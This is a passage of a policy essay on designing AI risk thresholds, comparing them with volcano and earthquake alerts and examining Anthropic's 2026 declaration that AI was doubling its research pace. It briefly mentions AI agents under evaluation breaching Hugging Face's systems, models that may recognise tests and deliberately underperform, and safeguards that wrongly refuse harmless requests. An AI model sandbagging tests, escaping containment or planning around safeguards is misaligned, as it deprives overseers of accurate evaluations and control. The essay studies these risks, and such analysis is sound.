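The alert threshold therefore has to be below 1/2.2, or about 46%, of the critical level, assuming a perfect test. If the test can read too low by a factor of two, the threshold has to be below half that, or about 23%. The table shows the same calculation for other schedules.

| Time between tests | Time to add safeguards | Growth in the gap | Highest alert threshold, perfect test | Highest alert threshold, test may read half the true level |
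|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 times | 68% | 34% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.2 times | 46% | 23% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3.2 times | 31% | 16% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 3.8 times | 26% | 13% |

Suppose a developer sets the critical level at a time horizon of 40 hours. If it tests every three months and needs one month to put safeguards in place, the alert threshold would be about 18 hours, or about 9 hours with the allowance for test error. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so this developer should have acted some time ago.

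Lowering the alert threshold from 46% to 23% to allow for test error means acting one doubling time, or 3.6 months, earlier. If the test turns out to be accurate, the safeguards start that much sooner than they needed to. A more accurate test would save most of that time.

Errors in the growth rate matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the 46% figure only to between 42% and 50%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for this would lower the alert threshold to 20%. The error would cancel out if the developer also defined the critical level as a score on the same test, but not if that level came from separate evidence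 about what an attacker needs.

The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. This 2.4-fold increase is more than the four-month buffer allows for, although some of it may be measurement error. Google tries to deal with such jumps by running extra tests when a model's abilities increase exceptionally fast.

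Above all, time horizon is only an indirect measure of dangerous ability. METR's measurements come largely from software tasks, and it is unclear how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Dangerous abilities can also grow at different rates. Gemini 3 Pro solved far more of the original hacking challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but on a test of virology troubleshooting it showed no significant change from earlier models. Ideally, a developer would calculate a separate buffer for each dangerous ability from its own growth rate, but most of these abilities have too few comparable results.

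### What false alarms cost

The burden of a false alarm is that of the precautions people take in response, so OpenAI's figures for its monitoring and training pause in the Astra case are useful here too. Developers often describe other burdens without giving numbers.

The most visible harm to users is the refusal of legitimate requests. Google lists excessive refusals as one of the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although these come from its general safety training as well as the cyber alert. When Anthropic switched on its classifiers for Opus 4, it called wrongly blocked requests inevitable. It expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and the extra computation to be moderate.

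Most of the requests that even a very good classifier blocks will be harmless, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests come from people trying to make a weapon, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. Most of these false alarms waste a few minutes of someone's time, which is far less disruptive than an unnecessary evacuation. But the same biologists may be blocked every day, so Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

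Restricting a model's hacking abilities can do more harm, because defenders use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers also have to weigh these benefits when setting thresholds and safeguards. Releasing a model to vetted defenders first, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon, keeps some of the benefit, but an unvetted small company or hospital still has to wait.

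The effects of a delay are harder to estimate. Google said in 2025 that it was taking extra time for safety tests on Deep Think, according to SecurityBrief US. At the current rate of progress, a model held back for a month after it is finished has a time horizon about 18% below the trend when it is released. That may matter little to most users, but a company with close competitors could lose customers over it.

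## A threshold met by expectation: Anthropic's research-acceleration rule in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The company had good reason to rely on a forecast, because proof that AI is speeding up research tends to arrive after the speed-up has begun. But Anthropic has kept much of the evidence private, so readers can't check the forecast.

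### What counts as doubling

Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
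2. Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in an ordinary year, which together have the effect of 9 times as much compute. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress is an 81-fold gain in a single year, not 18-fold. If compute still only tripled, training methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

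The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a company meets the threshold. Suppose its scores rose by 10 points a year, then by 15 for reasons unrelated to AI, and now rise by 19. The current pace is 1.9 times the first rate but less than 1.3 times the second. If the 15-point pace lasted three generations, the company has to reach 30 points a year to meet the threshold, instead of 20.

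*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, although it thought AI had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace. If the 2025 speed-up lasted long enough, it belongs in the baseline.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before AI could fully automate research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since then.

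In that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

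METR's staff read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. They thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

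### What METR found in the autumn

On the same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had interviewed about 15 employees and spent eleven weeks examining internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

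| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic.

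METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, or about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 on the main estimate. That share is probably enough to satisfy Anthropic's second condition, which doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

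The first condition is much closer. If the interval around 1.9 is read as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Someone who believed this would think the threshold probably hadn't been crossed, as most of the researchers did about July, but a 40% chance is enough to justify any precaution with a lower action threshold. So asking people whether a crossing is more likely than not doesn't settle whether to act.

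Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, was less hesitant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also argues that doubling progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, because they need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes nine times as much labour.

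Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need a tenfold speed-up, because the easiest ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match also depends on giving labour half the weight. If its weight were 30%, tripling the rate of improvement would take about 39 times as much labour.

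### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it revised its account of the threshold in successive securities filings, which Zinner compared. In the first, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

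In the 2 November version, Anthropic also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if this became technically possible, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

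Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, which sets out the model's test results and risks, the company wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a day later. In it, Anthropic said it had now determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

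The system card and the filing can both be right, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers where Anthropic's research is heading. Whakaari's alert level similarly fell in 2019 on a day when volcanologists thought another eruption within 24 hours was more likely than before. But someone who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold.

### Why an observation comes late

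Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure has changed. A benchmark score, for example, reflects work researchers did months earlier, because they have to test an idea and use it to train a model before they can test the model.

For example, suppose the pace of a company's research doubles overnight and stays at that rate. Suppose also that new ideas take four months to affect test scores, and that analysts measure progress over the previous 12 months.

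| Months since research doubled its pace | Pace that the analysts measure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 times the old rate |
| 7 | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times |
| 13 | 1.75 times |
| 16 | 2.0 times |

If the company acts only after observing a doubling, it acts after 16 months, when it has already made 32 months' worth of ordinary progress. A shorter measuring period would reduce the delay, but it would include fewer models, so the estimate would be noisier. Acting at a measured rate of 1.5 times ordinary progress would save six months, but the company would also respond to speed-ups that go no higher.

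Published estimates for Anthropic rose similarly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 in a system card from late September, about 1.7 in a later card, and then 1.9 from METR. The rise could mean that research was still speeding up, or that an earlier doubling was gradually showing up in the scores.

Data on unreleased models shorten the delay. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the figure from 1.7 to 1.9, and someone with data only on public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. METR could date each model from the day most employees had access to it, while outsiders have to wait for a public release, which may not happen.

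### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic can avoid this delay because it allows itself to act on an expectation. But "expect" is vague, because the rule gives neither a probability nor a period. One executive might expect a doubling if there is a 30% chance of it within a year, while another might require a 70% chance within three months. The filing of 10 November didn't clear this up because, as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

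Much of the supporting evidence is also missing from METR's public assessment. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters for the third condition, because a bottleneck could stop progress from accelerating further. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but readers can't examine its reasons.

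Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. Concern about disclosure is reasonable, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. According to Brinsa, METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

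METR's review makes the forecast more credible than an announcement alone would. Its staff controlled the methods and conclusions, took no payment from Anthropic, and saw at least some of the company's forecasts. They agreed that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly doubled. However, they were assessing progress up to that point and finished before the company made its determination, so their agreement does not extend to its forecast.

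Outsiders also have to consider what Anthropic gains from the forecast. It was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, about $58–64 billion in all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the original filing. Investors might therefore find faster research attractive, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate it. But US law punishes companies for misleading investors, and meeting the threshold brings burdensome safeguards. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these pressures had more effect.

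Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic had relied on such forecasts alone, it would not have declared the threshold met.

### What followed

Under the policy, once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. A separate roadmap gives more detail, but Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public aims that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

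Some of Anthropic's stricter promises, on external review and on delaying work, apply only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met for its overall progress, a day after writing that its newest model had not met it. On a literal reading, the declaration by itself triggers neither promise. Anthropic's plan for this threshold mentions external review, but the company explains in a footnote that the plan adds nothing to its commitments elsewhere.

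In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. By contrast, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra in August, as soon as it suspected that Astra had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced other measures in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the most advanced development. It presents Anthropic's voluntary measures, which include a training delay and a 14-day waiting period, as first steps towards these principles.

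So the delay and the waiting period seem to be a separate decision, since neither is on the policy's list of what Anthropic will do when it meets the threshold. The same evidence may well have prompted both decisions, because the proposed speed limits address the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. The measures go further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, in which he thought Anthropic had left nearly all pacing to industry-wide action. But an outsider can't use them as evidence that the threshold works, because Anthropic might have taken the same steps without it.

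### A timely warning or a late one?

The answer depends on what the warning was supposed to come before. If it was the doubling of progress, these are the possibilities:

| When progress reached twice the baseline | The declaration of 10 November was |
|---|---|
| By 15 July | About four months late |
| During October | Between ten days and six weeks late |
| After 10 November | Early, by an unknown amount |
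| Never | A false alarm |

Four months at twice the baseline pace equals eight months of ordinary progress. The first row is possible but not the most likely, given which way most of the researchers leaned. METR's October estimate was close to double, which suggests that Anthropic declared the threshold met around the time it was crossed, though that depends on the correct baseline. Either way, being allowed to act on expectations seems to have gained Anthropic little time, because it made the declaration five days after METR published an estimate of about twice the earlier pace, based on existing data.

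We cannot yet classify the declaration as a correct warning of serious harm or a false alarm. METR and Anthropic both judged the risk from the July models to be low, and nobody knows whether or when later models will cause a catastrophe. A future slowdown would not prove the forecast wrong, because Anthropic gave no date by which the doubling should appear. Volcano alerts have the same problem when the observatory doesn't say how long the warning lasts.

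Anthropic has promised further reports on the subject. Its policy requires a new risk report within six months of the last one, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. Outsiders could begin to score the forecast if that report included the pace Anthropic had expected in November and the date by which it expected to reach that pace.

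## Designing AI thresholds with this evidence

AI developers can learn more from the methods behind volcano and earthquake warnings than from the numbers. Nobody can apply the 10% action threshold for Vesuvius to an AI model, but the reasoning behind it can still be useful. Developers need to apply even the methods carefully, because AI differs from a natural hazard in several ways.

### Where the comparison breaks down

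At the AI Action Summit, the OECD and AISI brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, their account of the discussion, says to "beware the analogy" with those industries. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. Some participants thought it would be hard to set such figures for AI because there is little data on past incidents, the systems keep changing, and people use them for so many purposes. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

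That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't supply a base rate. A run of harmless releases is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through 100 releases without one. The models in those releases would also mostly be weaker than the next one.

Pinatubo in 1991 was closer to this situation than most volcanoes, since scientists had never monitored it and didn't know what warning signs had preceded its earlier eruptions. But Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues report in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that they dated charcoal from old deposits within weeks and found that Pinatubo erupted roughly every 500 to 1,000 years, most recently about 500 years earlier. People setting AI thresholds have no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

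An AI developer also has a conflict of interest that volcano monitors don't, because it creates the hazard, tests for it and loses money if it raises the alarm. The Pinatubo team faced a much milder suspicion, that its warnings were meant to help the Americans in talks over military bases. It responded by giving all its information to the Philippine civil defence office first, but an AI developer can't remove its conflict of interest so easily.

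People can halt an AI project but not an eruption. This is a great advantage, but it complicates forecasting because the chance of harm depends on what the developer does next. Forecasters therefore have to include a condition in each estimate, as in "a 15% chance of harm within a year if we release the model with its current safeguards".

AI can also react to being measured. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) introduces a UN study of the incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. It thinks practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity are a useful start but may not be enough. A test that caught every dangerous model last year could therefore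 miss the next one, even if the test is the same.

Finally, a finished model's abilities don't fade with time, as volcanic unrest does.

These differences mainly weaken rules that rely on a long record. They matter less for deciding which precautions are worth taking or for making sure that someone acts on a warning.

### Several levels, each with an action and a probability

An alert scale should have several levels, each stating the action to take. Pinatubo's five levels were useful mainly because civil defence officials and military commanders could plan a response to each. Many officials missed the finer points of the definitions, but they understood that level 3 meant urgent preparations and level 4 meant evacuation near the volcano. About 14,500 people left Clark Air Base on 10 June 1991, three days after the alert reached level 4 and five days before the main eruption. The mayor of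 the neighbouring city said the Americans were overreacting.

The earthquake experiment at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, tied its alert levels less closely to action. Its highest level, A, required a public warning. But when the US Geological Survey declared level A in November 1993, state officials decided not to require measures such as closing schools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Swarm of Quakes Triggers Alert in Central State*, they feared that a false alarm would lead people to ignore later warnings.

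Each level for an AI model should specify the safeguard, the person responsible and the deadline. Tying a burdensome action to a level can give people a reason not to raise the model to that level, as Anthropic found under its old policy. Starting with easier actions at the lower levels reduces that pressure, but the problem remains at the highest levels.

Parkfield did better at stating probabilities. The USGS gave one for each level:

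| Parkfield level | Chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours |
|---|---|
| D | 0.68% |
| C | 2.8% |
| B | 11% |
| A | 37% |

Anyone could compare these figures with their own action threshold, though some were partly guesswork. Scientists had a statistical model for how often small earthquakes precede large ones, but too little data on creep, the slow slipping of the fault. They therefore gave each creep signal the same probability of being followed by a large earthquake as a small earthquake that was about as unusual. AI developers would have to make similar judgements and should label them as judgements.

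Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Punongbayan and colleagues showed officials an event tree for Pinatubo, but they later wrote that its subjective figures implied a better understanding than they had. Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure, as long as the range comes with a time period and a condition. Even a range as wide as "between 5% and 60% this year" can be enough to settle some decisions.

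### A separate threshold for each measure: a worked case

Some industries already use more than one threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants. A member of the public may not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

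The cost-loss rule gives each precaution its own threshold. Suppose an AI developer puts the probability at 0.15 that a model in training will lead to a €1 billion disaster if work continues as planned. It is considering three measures, with these invented costs and benefits:

| Measure | Cost | Further loss it would prevent | Action threshold | Average saving at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | €1 million | €100 million | 0.01 | €15 million |
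| Restricted access | €30 million | €300 million | 0.1 | €45 million |
| Halt to training | €300 million | €600 million | 0.5 | €90 million |

The developer should add monitoring and restrict access but not halt training, because halting would cost €300 million and save an average of €90 million. The third column counts only the loss that remains after the cheaper measures, so that the developer doesn't count the same avoided loss more than once.

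If each measure prevents only half as much, the thresholds double to 0.02, 0.2 and 1. At a probability of 0.15, only monitoring is still worthwhile. A halt would break even only if disaster were certain.

A halt by one company could easily lose half its value in this way if a competitor soon finishes a similar model. This helps explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause by itself. If all the leading developers halted together, the threshold could return to 0.5.

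However, the case for an expensive measure can be stronger when a cheap one works poorly. If the developer drops restricted access for that reason, a fully effective halt would prevent €900 million of losses, so the threshold for a halt would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

Now suppose the measures work as planned, but testers can say only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.6. Monitoring is worthwhile anywhere in that range. Restricted access is worthwhile above 0.1, and a halt only above 0.5.

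To decide whether to restrict access or halt training, the developer can estimate how likely the high figure is to be correct. If the true figure is either 0.05 or 0.6, restricting access is worthwhile when the chance that it is 0.6 exceeds 9%, and halting training is worthwhile when that chance exceeds 82%. Most people this unsure which figure is correct would restrict access and keep training.

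They should also pay for better evidence. If 0.05 and 0.6 are equally likely, a test that settled which was correct would be worth up to €30 million for the decision about the halt alone, because there is a 50% chance it would show that a halt was needed, and that halt would save €60 million more than it cost. A short pause to run the test could be worthwhile even though a long halt is not.

The €1 billion is the weakest part of this calculation. If the disaster could kill billions of people, the thresholds become so small that almost any probability seems to justify a halt. A separate fixed limit on the worst outcomes might work better.

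### Leave room below the critical level

An alert threshold should be below the critical level, as in earthquake early warning. Experts can easily make the safety buffer too small, as they did at Pinatubo. Scientists there mapped how far old pyroclastic flows had reached and added a buffer of 1–2 km. They later concluded that the buffer should have been 5–10 km to protect people from surges of hot ash and gas in eruptions as large as the volcano's biggest.

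The map had a gap because such surges may leave no lasting deposit. AI tests can have similar gaps. For example, a buffer based on the known error of a hacking test doesn't account for a kind of attack the test leaves out. The buffer should be wider when a test covers less of the danger.

Capability is rising so quickly that a low alert threshold may soon apply to every new model, and people may stop paying attention. This is a reason for the first alert to trigger only measures that cause little disruption. Monitoring every advanced model is reasonable, but halting work on every one would need much stronger evidence.

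### Use separate evidence, and decide what doubt means

At Parkfield, scientists watched both small earthquakes and creep. If both met the criteria for level C, they declared level B, which had a stated probability about four times as high. They also downgraded creep signals after a week with rain unless other data confirmed them.

Separate evidence also prevented a mistake at Pinatubo. On 19 May 1991 a colleague overseas analysed some of the earthquake data and advised that the earthquakes were "not very dangerous". The team disregarded this advice because sulphur dioxide emissions were high and rising. Later research suggested another reason for the rise, so the gas was weaker evidence than it had seemed, but it still kept the team from relying on one reassuring analysis.

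The benefit of combining evidence depends on the evidence being independent. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a certain test result is four times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. That result raises the chance to 11%, and a second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 33%. If the second test just repeats the first, the chance stays at 11%. Developers should look for different kinds of evidence, such as a written test, a trial with human novices and reports of misuse. But they shouldn't wait for every kind to agree, because the slowest might arrive after the harm has happened.

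A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. In April 1991, scientists at Pinatubo could not tell whether steam explosions came from heated groundwater or rising magma. They recommended evacuating villages within 10 km anyway, and about 5,000 people moved into camps. Anthropic similarly applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has a milder default, under which developers accept that they will often need state-of-the-art measures unless they can use less advanced ones to "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

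AI tests rarely rule out a capability, so a default of acting on doubt could apply to almost every model. The default should therefore be the cheapest measure that gives adequate protection, and the developer should have to report the results of further tests by a set date. If those results are still unclear, the protection stays, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

### Let an outside body raise the level

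Someone other than the developer should be able to raise a model's level. At Pinatubo, only the director of the Philippine volcano institute could set the alert level, and the institute did not profit if people stayed in their homes.

The EU has part of such an arrangement. Under the AI Act, an independent scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, and a simple majority can approve an alert. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and request safeguards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

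The AI Act's scientific panel can start an investigation, but it can't impose a safeguard. It also depends on others for evidence, because the European Commission's AI Office may refuse a request for a developer's documents even after a third of the panel's members have authorised it. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel has contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment.

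Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. It would also require large developers to have at least one independent evaluator review their tests and risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic acknowledges that a government could also misuse the power to block deployments.

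An outside body may also raise too many alarms, since it doesn't bear the consequences. One compromise is to let it raise a level for, say, 30 days, after which the increase lapses unless the body publishes its reasons. Punongbayan and colleagues warn that only one person or group should have the authority to set a level, because conflicting levels would cause confusion. Applying the higher level whenever the developer and the outside body disagree would avoid that.

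### Lower the level on evidence, not on quiet

Pinatubo's rules required scientists to keep the alert at level 4 for a week after activity decreased, and at level 3 for 72 hours. Earthquakes can die down just before an eruption because the magma has already broken through most of the rock. A sudden fall in sulphur dioxide was even one reason scientists raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June.

Developers should be similarly suspicious of a sudden fall in an AI model's score on a dangerous task. The model may have become safer, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. They should find out which before relaxing any precautions.

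Parkfield's alerts expired after 72 hours. During the October 1992 alert, the stated odds of an earthquake fell from 40% to 15% before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Waiting provides no such reassurance about an AI model, so a developer should lower the alert level only when the evidence, its safeguards or outside defences improve.

Each level should have a review date, as volcano alert levels do. The reviewer should also check whether the scale still makes sense. If every model has been at the top level for a year, the developer needs to add a level for the next danger and keep the safeguards attached to the old one.

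### Keep score in public

A warning scheme needs a published record that outsiders can score. The USGS decided in advance that a level A alert at Parkfield would count as a false alarm if the expected earthquake did not follow within 72 hours. It also published a history of the alert levels it declared.

The scheme issued level A alerts in October 1992 and November 1993, and both were false alarms. Even if the stated chances of 37% and 33% were right, there was a 42% chance that both alerts would be false alarms. The agency's long-range forecast from 1985 did worse. It gave a 90% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 6 by 1993, but the earthquake came in 2004. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports that the earthquake had no obvious precursors, so a better threshold would not have helped.

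AI developers can't score forecasts of catastrophe in this way, and successful safeguards would prevent some of the events needed to check them. Developers can score smaller forecasts, such as the chance that the next model will pass a certain hacking test by March. They should publish each of these forecasts before the test and the result afterwards, and also report when they considered raising a level and decided not to. Bad scores would be a reason to distrust a developer's larger claims, though good scores wouldn't prove that it can predict a disaster.

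### Fixed tripwires or judgement

A fixed threshold is most useful when people would rather not act. Koessler and colleagues point out that once companies know a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit beforehand makes that harder. At Parkfield, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck late on a Monday evening and set off the first level A alert, and the rules let the agency skip a review.

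Pinatubo's criteria left more to judgement. On 3 June 1991 the team considered raising the alert to level 3 but waited, partly because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised it two days later, and large explosions began a week after that. Punongbayan and colleagues wish they had worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up evacuation preparations.

A preset limit can also shift pressure onto the people who estimate the risk. If a company may not release a model with a risk above 1%, its staff have a reason to estimate the risk at 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. That would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total estimate.

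Fixed rules work badly when the hazard changes. Pinatubo's scale was designed for the build-up to a large explosion, but level 5 was defined only as "eruption in progress". In July 1992 a lava dome began to grow quietly inside the crater. Because this was technically an eruption, the institute declared level 5 and kept it there until December, although residents could see nothing happening. Punongbayan and colleagues think they probably lost some of the credibility they had earned in 1991 as a result. The institute then rewrote the scale so that dome growth counted only as level 4. An AI tripwire similarly stops being useful once nearly every model sets it off.

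Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform but not determine decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. Crossing a threshold could, for example, oblige a company to commission outside tests or notify a regulator that can veto the release.

This evidence suggests using fixed rules for less disruptive measures and judgement for more disruptive ones. In the worked case, a worrying result would automatically trigger monitoring and restricted access, while people would have a few days to decide whether to call a halt. Anyone cancelling an automatic measure would need to give written reasons and get approval from someone who doesn't profit from the release.

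Developers also need a way to correct a bad tripwire. They should be able to tighten it immediately, but a looser version should apply only to models they have not yet tested. Otherwise they could loosen the tripwire after seeing a model's results.

### How escalation rules handled ten AI incidents

Governments also need rules for deciding which AI incidents call for a wider response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. Three kinds of event trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the files needed to run a model; and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the criteria cover AI's role, links to earlier cases, severity, spread across borders, whether the harm is permanent, and near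 misses.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
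| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, but less well for large numbers of small harms. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, too low to escalate, so the team had to assess the images together.

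Even then, the result seems to have depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok and chatbot cases escalated because of their combined severity, which required a score of at least 4, but that neither case reached 4 in any single category on the written scale.

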